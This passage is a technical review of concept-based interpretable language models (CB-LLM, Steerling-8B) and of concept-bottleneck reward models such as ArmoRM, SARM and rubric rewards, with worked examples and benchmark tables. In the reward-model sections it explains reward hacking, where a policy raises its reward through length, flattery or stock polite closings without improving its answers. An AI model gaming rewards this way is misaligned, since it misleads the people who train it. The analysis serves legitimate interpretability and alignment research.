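Inversion stays close to chance even on familiar combinations, although the heads predict the desired attributes from the inverted codes. Average codes reach 55% to 76% on one unseen combination (negative, male, American food, present tense). The last two columns are a better basis for comparison because they cover half of all the combinations, and average codes lead there by 7 to 19 points. The strongest published system using GPT-2 Medium does better, scoring 68.7% and 65.8% on the two tests.

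Bing and Shao trace the failure to codes unlike any the generator was trained on. A head with two possible answers responds to only one direction in the 32-dimensional space, and nothing in the inversion loss keeps the code within its usual range. Inverted codes lay about 3.3 to 3.7 times as far from the centre of the training codes as the code of a real review, and average codes about 0.5 to 0.6 times as far. In LLaMA, an inverted code changed the hidden states by 3.3 times their original size at the first layer and 85 times at the last. The output often repeated words in a loop or was unrelated to restaurants.

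In support of this diagnosis, adding a penalty for distance from the training codes raised accuracy on familiar combinations to 57.4% for GPT-2 and 52.8% for LLaMA, and lowered GPT-2's perplexity from about 130 to about 20. Average codes still did much better, at 67.7% and 81.7%, so distance isn't the whole explanation. Averaging also removes the peculiarities of individual reviews. When Bing and Shao averaged the codes of 256 real reviews with the same attributes, accuracy was within 0.4 points of the trained network's.

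Even a code within the normal range may not separate the attributes. Bing and Shao built codes by taking the part for one attribute from one review and the rest from another. With LLaMA on the restaurant reviews, only about 6% of the resulting texts had the intended value for every attribute. The name of each block of numbers in the code is therefore a poor guide to what changing that block will do.

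None of this shows that steering fails in CB-LLM. Its intervention involves no search, and the concept scores go straight to the final linear layer, so earlier layers can't amplify an unusual value. Bing and Shao ran CB-LLM's published Yelp model and reproduced its steerability of 0.95 exactly. But a score of 100 is probably far above what the concept layer produces for real text. It would be useful to measure steerability and perplexity at smaller values, such as the highest scores the concept layer gives to training texts.

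A high steerability score, as measured for CB-LLM, doesn't establish that the text is readable. On Yelp, Bing and Shao's inverted codes produced text with a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text from the codes of real reviews. Accuracy on this degraded text was 0.50 with one sentiment classifier, which is chance, but 0.92 with the RoBERTa classifier used to evaluate CB-LLM. The degraded text may still have contained some words associated with the intended sentiment. This is more likely than Bing and Shao's explanation that RoBERTa labels degraded text as positive by default, because RoBERTa also labelled 83% of the texts meant to be negative as negative. CB-LLM's own score of 0.95 is unlikely to come from degraded text, because its perplexity on Yelp is much lower, but readers need both numbers to rule this out.

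## Pretraining a language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with 33,732 named concepts from the start, whereas CB-LLM adds at most 14 to a generator that was already pretrained without them. Guide Labs announced the model and released its weights in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026), and published a technical report in June. All the results below are the company's own, including those of its human study.

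Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with about eight billion parameters. It learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. A special mask token stands in for each hidden token, and the model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words. Training with the mask also teaches the model to represent a missing word, which helps in measuring how much each word of a prompt matters. The concept layer doesn't require a diffusion model, and the company has also added it to ordinary next-token models.

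### Building a list of 33,732 concepts

Training a concept layer on more than a trillion tokens requires concept labels for all of that text. Guide Labs found no suitable list of concepts, so it built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages.

1. Mistral-Small, an open language model, tags a sample of 6.6 million documents, split into 44 million chunks. Most chunks are roughly 150 tokens long. The tags cover topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about fishing in a Pokémon episode received "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "lure-use", among others.
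2. An algorithm sorts the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral-Small rates how coherent each cluster is, and about 17,000 fail. It then writes a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest, and near-duplicates are merged. This leaves about 33,600 topics, to which the designers add short lists of tones, demographic references and labels related to AI alignment.
3. A small classifier, trained on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, labels the whole pretraining corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

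Mistral-Small also rated how clearly each label was present in its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62, and the classifier's labels on new chunks averaged 2.94. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which suggests that Mistral-Small was not lenient in grading its own tags. A larger concern is that Steerling-8B learned from the classifier's labels, many of which mark a concept that is barely in the text.

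To test the names in the blind study, Guide Labs sampled 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the others. For each concept, it listed the words that are unusually common in chunks with that label. Nine people read the lists, wrote their own names for them and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of their 303 responses, as borderline in 27% and as incoherent or noisy in 17%.

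Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another person | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
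| A deliberately generic phrase | 1.62 | 8 |

This is good evidence for the naming step, especially since the human names should have had an advantage: they were written from the same word lists that the raters used. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, and nobody in it read a chunk of text. "Wine" may be an excellent name for a list containing "bottle" and "vineyard" even if the classifier often attaches the label to articles about beer. The study also can't show whether Steerling-8B's own scores for "wine" respond to text about wine.

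### Splitting a logit into three parts

The concept layer comes after the model's 32 transformer layers and just before the output head. From a token's hidden state h, two small networks compute a score kᵢ for each named concept and a score uⱼ for each of 101,196 unnamed units. All the scores lie between 0 and 1. Every concept and every unit also has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the hidden state is written as

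h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

where the residual ε is whatever the first two sums leave over. If W_y is the output head's row of weights for token y, that token's logit splits in the same way:

z_y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

In the final model, only the 32 highest-scoring named concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unnamed units count for any one token.

Suppose the model has to complete "The noodles were lovely, but the wine was" with "overpriced" or "superb". The concepts and numbers below are illustrative.

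| Part of the hidden state | Score | Contribution to "overpriced" | Contribution to "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and value for money | 0.80 | 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.20 | 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Critical tone | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.50 × (−0.8) = −0.40 |
| Wine | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| All named concepts | | 1.77 | −0.05 |
| All unnamed units | | 2.85 | 2.75 |
| Residual | | 0.65 | 0.45 |
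| Logit | | 5.27 | 3.15 |

The logits differ by 2.12, so "overpriced" is about eight times as probable as "superb" (e^2.12 ≈ 8.3). If a user sets the price score to 0 and changes nothing else, the difference falls to 1.00 and "overpriced" is 2.7 times as probable. The user could calculate this effect from the table before running the model.

The residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, even if every concept vector is random. The layer therefore places no limit on what the trained model can compute. A correction like the one above works only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual after the change would cancel the correction completely.

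*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that was closer to a true bottleneck. It had no residual, so only the named and unnamed parts reached the output head. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a smaller model and kept the residual, because without it accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

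### Giving the parts different jobs

The formula works with any vectors, so training has to give the named concepts meaning and make the prediction depend partly on them. Training adds three losses to the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens.

The concept loss has to work with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't show which words express the concept. It therefore computes the probability that concept c appears in at least one token t of the chunk:

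P_c = 1 − Πₜ (1 − k_{c,t})

For a three-token chunk with scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, P_c is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.71. The loss then compares P_c with the chunk's label. A single token with a high score, even a comma, is enough to make P_c high. Many tiny scores can have the same effect, since 150 tokens with a score of 0.02 each give P_c = 0.95. The loss therefore teaches the model which concepts belong to a chunk, but provides little information about which tokens should have high scores.

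It also treats every unlabeled concept as absent. When Guide Labs trained the Atlas classifier, it treated missing labels as unknown, because nobody had checked which concepts a chunk lacked. The classifier can also assign only a limited number of concepts to each chunk. Some concepts treated as absent in Steerling-8B's training data must therefore be present.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed units to represent what the named concepts miss. It penalises ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖², where û is the unnamed part and k̂* is the named part computed from the true labels, so little is left for the residual to represent.

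The independence loss discourages the unnamed units from repeating what the named concepts already express. It penalises the covariance between the two parts, which measures only linear relationships. Guide Labs argues that a linear measure is exactly what is needed, because the logits are a linear function of both parts. But the previous section's example of two unnamed units showed that units can have no linear relationship with a concept and still make the next word depend on it.

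Two further techniques push the model to use its named concepts. Teacher forcing gives the output head the named part computed from the true labels instead of from the model's own scores. It was used every time at the start of pretraining and half the time by the end, then phased out during a final stage of 150 billion tokens that the company calls mid-training. It is meant to prevent leakage, because the token loss can't add extra information to scores that come from the labels. Residual dropout randomly removes the residual during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the model can't rely on it.

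Teacher forcing seems to help a great deal in making concept vectors match their names. When Guide Labs phased out all teacher forcing early in the pretraining of a smaller model, ordinary performance stayed the same, but a rating of how well the vectors matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when half the teacher forcing remained.

### Four metrics and what they leave out

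Guide Labs summarises the interpretability of its models with four numbers, measured here after mid-training.

| Metric | What it compares | Steerling-8B | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Predicted concepts and chunk labels | 0.002 | Lower |
| Concept independence loss | Named and unnamed parts | 1.546 | Lower |
| Concept contribution | Named and unnamed parts together, against the residual | 0.876 | Higher |
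| Known concept alignment | A concept's name and the tokens its vector promotes | 3.77 out of 5 | Higher |

A concept loss of 0.002 may not show that the model has learned to predict concepts, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. The Atlas classifier assigned about eight concepts to each chunk in its own test. A model that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0023 per concept. If the reported loss is also an average over concepts, as its size suggests, it is indistinguishable from this baseline after rounding.

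In the release announcement, Guide Labs reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. Ignoring the text would give 50%, so the scores clearly respond to the text. But with so many absent concepts, an AUC of 96.2% still allows a lot of false alarms. If this means that a concept present in a chunk outranks 96.2% of the absent ones, then about 1,280 absent concepts still score higher on average.

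The independence loss has no natural scale, so it is useful mainly for comparing versions of the same model. It rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, when the model relied more on its own concept scores and most of the input was hidden. Mid-training lowered it from 1.907 to 1.546, after the company added a term to keep the residual independent of the named concepts as well.

Concept contribution is the easiest of the four to misread. If N, U and R are the contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed units and the residual to a token's logit, the metric is the average of

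(|N| + |U|) / (|N| + |U| + |R|)

For "overpriced" in the example, the metric is (1.77 + 2.85)/5.27 = 0.88, almost the same as Steerling-8B's average. The named concepts supply only 1.77/5.27, or 34%, of that logit. If they supplied 0.02 and the unnamed units 4.60, the metric would still be 0.88, even though the concepts a person can read would contribute almost nothing to the logit.

The share of a prediction that named concepts explain must therefore be smaller than 0.876, and the tables in the technical report don't give it separately. One of the report's examples suggests that it could be very small. A user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the top five concepts for part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". The five contributions range from 0.0064 to 0.017. If these are shares of the total, they add up to about 5%. If they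 are amounts added to the logits, as the report's formula for a chunk implies, removing any one of them would hardly change the text. This is only one example, but these are the concepts the method ranked highest.

Even a separate figure for the named concepts would need careful interpretation, because contributions can cancel out. If N is +5, U is −5 and R is +1, the metric is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the named and unnamed parts cancel and the whole logit comes from the residual. A contribution also affects the choice of word only if it differs between words. In the earlier example, the unnamed units add nearly the same amount to both logits, so the named concepts account for 1.82 of the difference of 2.12, or 86%. Measuring how much each part contributes to the differences between the logits of likely words would be more useful than measuring its share of a single logit.

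Guide Labs reports in its release announcement that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the residual contributes little to performance on them. The company concludes that the model relies mostly on concepts, "both supervised or discovered". The discovered concepts are the unnamed units, and removing them as well would show how much of the model's ability the named concepts can support.

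Known concept alignment is the only one of the four that uses the concepts' names. Mistral-Small rates how well a concept's name and description match the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. A rating of 4 means that most of the tokens fit, with minor noise, so 3.77 is a fairly good average. However, the rating assesses only the vectors, not the scores that the model gives to concepts. A vector for "wine" could promote "vineyard" and "bottle" even if the model gives "wine" a high score in articles about beer.

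### Steering towards and away from a concept

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, a user adds the concept's vector to the hidden states. The method first scales the vector to length one, giving e, and adds γe at every masked position in each layer from a chosen one onwards. The same γ would have much more effect for some concepts than for others, so the method sets

γ = τ / max_v(e·W_v)

where the maximum is over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The strongest direct effect on any logit is then always τ. Because the vector enters before the last layers, its total effect also depends on how those layers respond. Steering therefore isn't the same as editing a score in the logit table, and the exact split can't predict its result.

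Guide Labs tested steering on 72 random concepts, with continuations of 128 tokens. Mistral-Small gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The harmonic mean of the two average scores also runs from 0 to 2 and is low if either average is low.

| Model version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
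| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, concept vector | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, concept vector | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.156, slightly more than steering the final model. The two scores come from different versions of the model, and mid-training may well have improved its response to prompts too. The only advantage of steering over prompting in these results is that it expresses the concept more strongly, but it also considerably reduces quality. The test follows AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which, according to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering. AxBench's scores aren't directly comparable with these because the models differ.

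After pretraining, steering failed completely for about a third of concepts, mostly less frequent ones. Adding the concept's own vector never raised its score, however strong the addition. To address this, Guide Labs added four short phases of steering training during mid-training, using about 400 million tokens with concept labels for individual words. The model learned to give an added concept a high score and to favour words typical of it.

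In a comparison on a shorter mid-training run, the practice raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139. The model could therefore already express concepts nearly as well without the practice, which mainly made the steered text read better.

Steering away from a concept requires an extra step. The obvious method is to subtract the concept's effect from every logit, but some tokens have a negative effect to begin with, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. When Guide Labs did this for a concept about publishing, it suppressed "ISBN" and "Penguin" but promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". The company therefore subtracts only positive effects:

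new z_v = z_v − s · max(0, e·W_v)

where s sets the strength. With s = 10, a token whose effect is 0.9 loses 9 from its logit. A token whose effect is −0.6 would gain 6 under the simple method but stays the same under this one. The rule is applied together with a negative γ in the earlier layers. By itself, it lowers the same words by the same amount everywhere, so suppressing publishing could also make it harder to write "press the button". The steering benchmark tests only whether a concept appears when wanted, so its scores don't show how well suppression works.

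### Whether the concepts drive the output

Training a model on concept labels can make it look interpretable without making its decisions depend on the concepts. The concept loss and the independence loss are both training objectives and metrics, and the reconstruction loss and residual dropout push up a third metric, concept contribution. Good values on these metrics show that the training worked as intended. All three values would stay the same if someone shuffled the concepts' names after training, so that "wine" became "tax law".

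Known concept alignment is stronger evidence because it would collapse after such a shuffle. Guide Labs emphasises that no pretraining objective directly rewards this alignment, but teacher forcing rewards it indirectly. The classifier labels a complete chunk, including the words that the model has to fill in. When the output head receives the true label "wine", it can predict those hidden words better if the vector for "wine" promotes "bottle" and "vineyard". A high alignment score is therefore expected. It shows that the vectors encode the vocabulary of their topics, but not how much the model uses them when it has to choose a topic itself.

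Much of that choice happens before the concept layer. Suppose the model is asked, as in the previous experiments, which of two candidates would make the better nurse, and it prefers the woman because of her gender. When it writes her name, the concept layer might show high scores for "nursing careers" and "professional qualifications". Both scores could be accurate, and both could contribute to the logit of her name. But the model would have compared the candidates in the 32 layers below, where gender could decide the result without the concept layer ever showing a high score for gender.

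Guide Labs does not claim to explain those layers. It calls inherent interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", meaning that the guarantee covers certain questions about an output but not others. The guarantee has five conditions.

1. The concept variables are part of the computation.
2. Their stated contributions predict what happens when someone changes them.
3. The model has met such changes in training.
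4. The names describe the variables accurately.
5. The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

These conditions are a reasonable standard, and they account for the main ways a concept layer can fail. The company accepts that leakage breaks the fourth condition, and that a dominant residual would leave a split that is exact but "practically vacuous". It doesn't apply the same reasoning to a dominant unnamed part, which would be equally unreadable. Steerling-8B meets the first two conditions by design, at least for changes made in the concept layer. There is partial evidence that it meets the fourth, and whether it meets the fifth depends on whether unnamed units count.

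Guide Labs partly addresses the problem of the earlier layers by tracing outputs back to the prompt. It moves each prompt token's embedding in small steps from the mask's embedding to its real value, and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. The same calculation can show which words raised a concept's score. In the nursing question, it might reveal that "she" had a large effect on the answer, which the concept scores could miss. Guide Labs argues that this is more reliable in Steerling-8B than in other models because Steerling-8B was trained with masks in place of missing words. This argument holds for the starting point, but the steps in between are blends of a mask and a word, which the model did not see in training. The method also shows only which words mattered, not what the model did with them.

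Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output. The release announcement says these texts "drove the output", but the technical report claims only that they are similar to it.

Because the weights are public, other researchers could settle more of this by removing the unnamed units, or by editing one detail of a prompt and checking whether the change in the answer shows up in the named concepts.

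Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, are trained without concept labels. Each word has several learned "sense vectors", and the model predicts from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text. Without labels, the model can't learn to imitate them, but a person has to work out what each sense means after training, as with the latent concepts in ordinary networks. A transformer computes the weights, so a Backpack also doesn't explain why a particular sense got a large weight in a particular sentence. Guide Labs notes that these models are much smaller than Steerling-8B.

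## Reward models that score named attributes

A concept bottleneck can also go into the reward model that scores a language model's answers during training. It fits more easily there than in a generator because a reward model produces one number for a complete answer instead of choosing among thousands of tokens, so a dozen named attributes might be enough.

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a chatbot to match people's preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model, usually a language model with an output head that gives a single number, learns to predict these choices. The chatbot, called the policy, then learns to write answers that get high rewards.

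The Bradley-Terry formula connects the rewards to the choices. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.9 mean that a person would choose the first answer about 75% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log P over the choices people made.

Any reward that predicts people's choices will satisfy this formula. If people tend to choose long answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to favour length and flattery, and nobody could detect this from a single score. The policy would then produce longer and more flattering answers. Raising the reward without improving the answer is called reward hacking.

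A bottleneck splits the reward into attribute scores cₖ and weights wₖ:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ cₖ(x, y)

The preference depends only on the differences between the two answers' scores, so an attribute on which both answers score the same has no effect. If length is one of the attributes, its weight shows how much the model directly rewards length.

### Ratings combined by logistic regression

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gets its attribute scores by prompting a language model. GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5-XL rates each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 attributes, including helpfulness, factuality and readability, and the answer's length is used as a fourteenth. A logistic regression then predicts which of two answers people preferred from the differences in their scores. A separate regression was fitted to 20,000 examples from each of two datasets,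 HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and SHP (questions from online forums).

To test the preference models, Go and colleagues had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt. Claude 2 then compared the answer each preference model scored highest with a random one from the same 16.

| Preference model | Wins, HH-RLHF | Wins, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 attributes, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
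| 14 attributes, Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Helpfulness rating alone, Flan-T5-XL | 70.7% | – |
| Single opaque score, same data | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Single opaque score, much more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

On HH-RLHF, the attributes clearly help when there is little preference data. But the helpfulness rating alone accounts for most of Flan-T5's advantage over the opaque model with the same data. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a pretrained language model to rate responses, rather than from splitting the rating into separate attributes. Helpfulness is also nearly the same as the outcome, since both datasets consist of comparisons based on helpfulness.

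Flan-T5's largest coefficient, 0.420, belongs to "fail-to-consider-context". Despite the attribute's name, a rating of 10 means that the answer takes the context into account. The prompt asks whether the answer fails to do this but then defines the scale the other way round, which could confuse a small model as well as a reader. The coefficients are 0.124 for "easy-to-understand" and −0.120 for "readability", presumably because the two attributes overlap so much.

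### Weights that depend on the prompt

The same weights may not suit every prompt. Suppose a user asks, "I found a mushroom with white gills. Can I fry it?" Answer A is a cheerful, detailed recipe that ends with a brief warning. Answer B tells the user in two sentences not to eat the mushroom, because some deadly mushrooms have white gills. The scores (out of 10) and weights are illustrative.

| Attribute | A | B | Fixed weight | Effect on A's lead | Weight for this prompt | Effect on A's lead |
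|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 6 | 8 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Detail | 9 | 3 | 0.3 | +1.8 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Friendliness | 9 | 4 | 0.2 | +1.0 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Safety | 2 | 9 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Difference in reward | | | | +0.8 | | −3.0 |
| Probability of preferring A | | | | 0.69 | | 0.05 |

The fixed weights might work well for questions about pasta, but here they favour the dangerous answer. Changing only the weights reverses the preference.

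ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, starts from an ordinary reward model based on Llama-3 8B. A linear layer learns to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from the hidden state at the end of the answer. A separate neural network, the gate, takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights, one for each rating, that add up to 1.

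Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so any such weighted average would favour long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each score before weighting it:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

They choose λᵢ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. If λ for helpfulness is 0.6, an answer that scores 8 for helpfulness and 9 for verbosity gets an adjusted score of 2.6, while one that scores 7 and 4 gets 4.6.

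The correction is easy to inspect, but it removes the correlation only on average. Length could still raise the reward for some kinds of prompt, or lower it where a longer answer is better. A policy trained on the reward may also write answers quite unlike those in UltraFeedback. The adjusted score no longer measures helpfulness alone, so it needs a different name.

On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the model it was built from. Some of that gain may come from the additional training data rather than the attributes.

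### What a reader can learn when a network sets the weights

ArmoRM's gate computes its weights from the prompt alone, so two answers to the same prompt get the same weights. This makes its explanations more useful than those of De Santis and colleagues' classifiers, in which networks compute the weights from the same text that they classify. ArmoRM's preference between the two answers depends only on their 19 adjusted scores, and an answer that does at least as well on all of them is never ranked lower. Flattering the user can help an answer only if it affects one of the scores.

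A reader of the mushroom table can therefore see why B won, but not why safety had a weight of 0.5. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, so nobody could read a general rule from it. Its weights might depend on danger in the prompt, or on something irrelevant, such as the user's spelling. One test would be to reword prompts without changing their meaning and check whether the weights change.

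The scores are a bigger problem because ArmoRM reads all 19 from a network already trained to predict overall preferences. If that network learned to score flattery highly, flattery could also raise the helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues suggest that a decomposable reward might reveal that 60% of a score comes from length, but it would reveal only the part that comes through a separate length attribute, and not any effect of length on the other attribute scores.

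*reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through a network's layers the difference between two answers reaches half its final size. This happened about 90% of the way through in a single-score model from the company Skywork, and earlier and at more varied depths in ArmoRM. The paper attributes ArmoRM's result to the gate, but that explanation is uncertain because the two models also differ in their training. The depth at which a preference appears also doesn't show the reasons for it.

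### Choosing which attributes to label

Rating every answer on every attribute is expensive. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by collecting only the most informative labels. Its model, CB-RM, has ten attributes and, like ArmoRM, uses a network to set their weights from the prompt. But these weights can be negative, so an answer could score lower because it is more honest.

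Each label records which of two answers is better on one attribute. The system chooses the label with the greatest expected information gain:

gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is a plausible model's probability that the first answer is better on the attribute, the averages are over several such models, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.) If two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is about 0.53 bits, because a label would show which model is right. If both give 0.5, the gain is zero, because both already rate the two answers as equally likely to be better.

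On UltraFeedback, with labels from a GPT-4o-based judge, this rule improved attribute accuracy faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the attributes with the largest predicted variance made little difference, perhaps because variance doesn't distinguish disagreement between models from a close comparison.

Accuracy in predicting preferences was about the same for every rule, so more accurate attribute scores didn't lead to better predictions. Checking only the predictions would not have revealed that the explanations had improved.

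Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM for its overlapping attributes, uneven labelling across datasets and untested attribute scores. They also avoid starting from a network that may have seen the same preference data. They found that attribute labels brought no improvement with such networks.

### Rewards from sparse-autoencoder features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, do without attribute labels. Their model, SARM, uses the kind of sparse autoencoder that HypotheSAEs uses to find concepts. The autoencoder first learns features from the hidden states at the ends of sentences, halfway through Llama-3. SARM then discards the later layers and computes

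r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the last token of the answer. In the version based on Llama-3 8B, at most 192 of 65,536 features can be active at once. The weights are fixed, so the step from features to reward is easier to follow than in ArmoRM.

The features are harder to understand. GPT-4o names each one from passages that activate it. "Calculations and programming" has a positive weight, so an answer may score higher for showing a calculation, even a wrong one. "Ethical considerations" also has a positive weight, and one of the passages that activate it is the polite closing "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so a policy could learn to end every answer that way.

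What the features mean can also change during training. Zhang and colleagues freeze the autoencoder's encoder but continue to train the layers below it on preference data, and nothing in that stage requires a feature to keep its original meaning. They name the features after this training, which helps, but by then a feature may partly encode that people prefer the answer.

To test whether they could control the reward model, they multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other rewards hardly changed, so the edit was fairly selective. But an unwanted rise in rewards for bad answers to safety prompts would be hard to see, because those rewards were grouped with all the rewards unrelated to safety.

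### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench. In most of it, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The first three scores below are from that paper, and the last two are from Zhang and colleagues' comparison. QRM is another model that divides the reward into attributes.

| Reward model | Form of the reward | Score |
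|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1 8B | Single score | 84.1 |
| QRM, Gemma-2 27B | Attributes | 76.7 |
| SARM-4B | Autoencoder features | 73.8 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama-3.1 8B | Single score | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, Llama-3 8B | Attributes | 66.5 |

Zhang and colleagues write that SARM is the best of the models they compare, but 17 models rank above it in Malik and colleagues' table. The comparison with the older Skywork model is more informative, because SARM was trained on the preference data released with that model. SARM did slightly better with about half as many layers. Its score fell to 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced the pretrained encoder, so the autoencoder's features seem to help.

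A reward model can therefore have a readable last step without losing accuracy, although the best model here produces a single score. Differences in data and in the underlying language model probably matter at least as much as the form of the reward.

Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that their scores predict success well when a reward model picks the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, results can be much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

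### A new list of attributes for every prompt

"Helpfulness" means something different for a dosage question and a birthday poem. Rubric and checklist rewards account for this by using criteria written for each prompt. These rewards are still concept bottlenecks if they depend only on the scores for those criteria, but the set of concepts changes from one prompt to the next.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria from a prompt and a reference answer. A judge marks each criterion cⱼ as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

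r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that only recommends 150 units meets the safe-dose criterion and avoids the pitfall, for a reward of 1.9/5.3 = 0.36. An answer that works through the formula, uses the patient's data and recommends all 780 units could get 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 from a lenient judge, because the other criteria it meets can outweigh the dangerous dose in a weighted sum.

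Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. But it isn't a bottleneck, because the judge can combine the criteria in any way, and its rating can depend on things that aren't in the rubric.

Qwen2.5-7B, trained on medical prompts with this single-rating method, scored 35.9% on 1,000 other prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored 31.7% when the judge was given only the reference answer and 23.9% when the judge was given neither the reference answer nor a rubric. Rubrics written by people gave a similar score of 34.8%. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the exact weights seem to matter little.

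In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) derive criteria from the ways answers can fail. Smaller models write answers of varying quality, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, turns the possible failures into yes/no questions with importance weights. The larger model then scores new answers from 0 to 100 on each question. It also writes a short program for any question that code can check, such as whether the answer contains a certain word. The policy is trained to prefer whichever of two answers has the higher weighted average.

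The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from different judges. FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's.

| Source of preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.6 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
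| 72B judge, one overall score | 81.5 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge, four fixed attributes | 80.8 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| 72B judge, checklist for each prompt | 84.4 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
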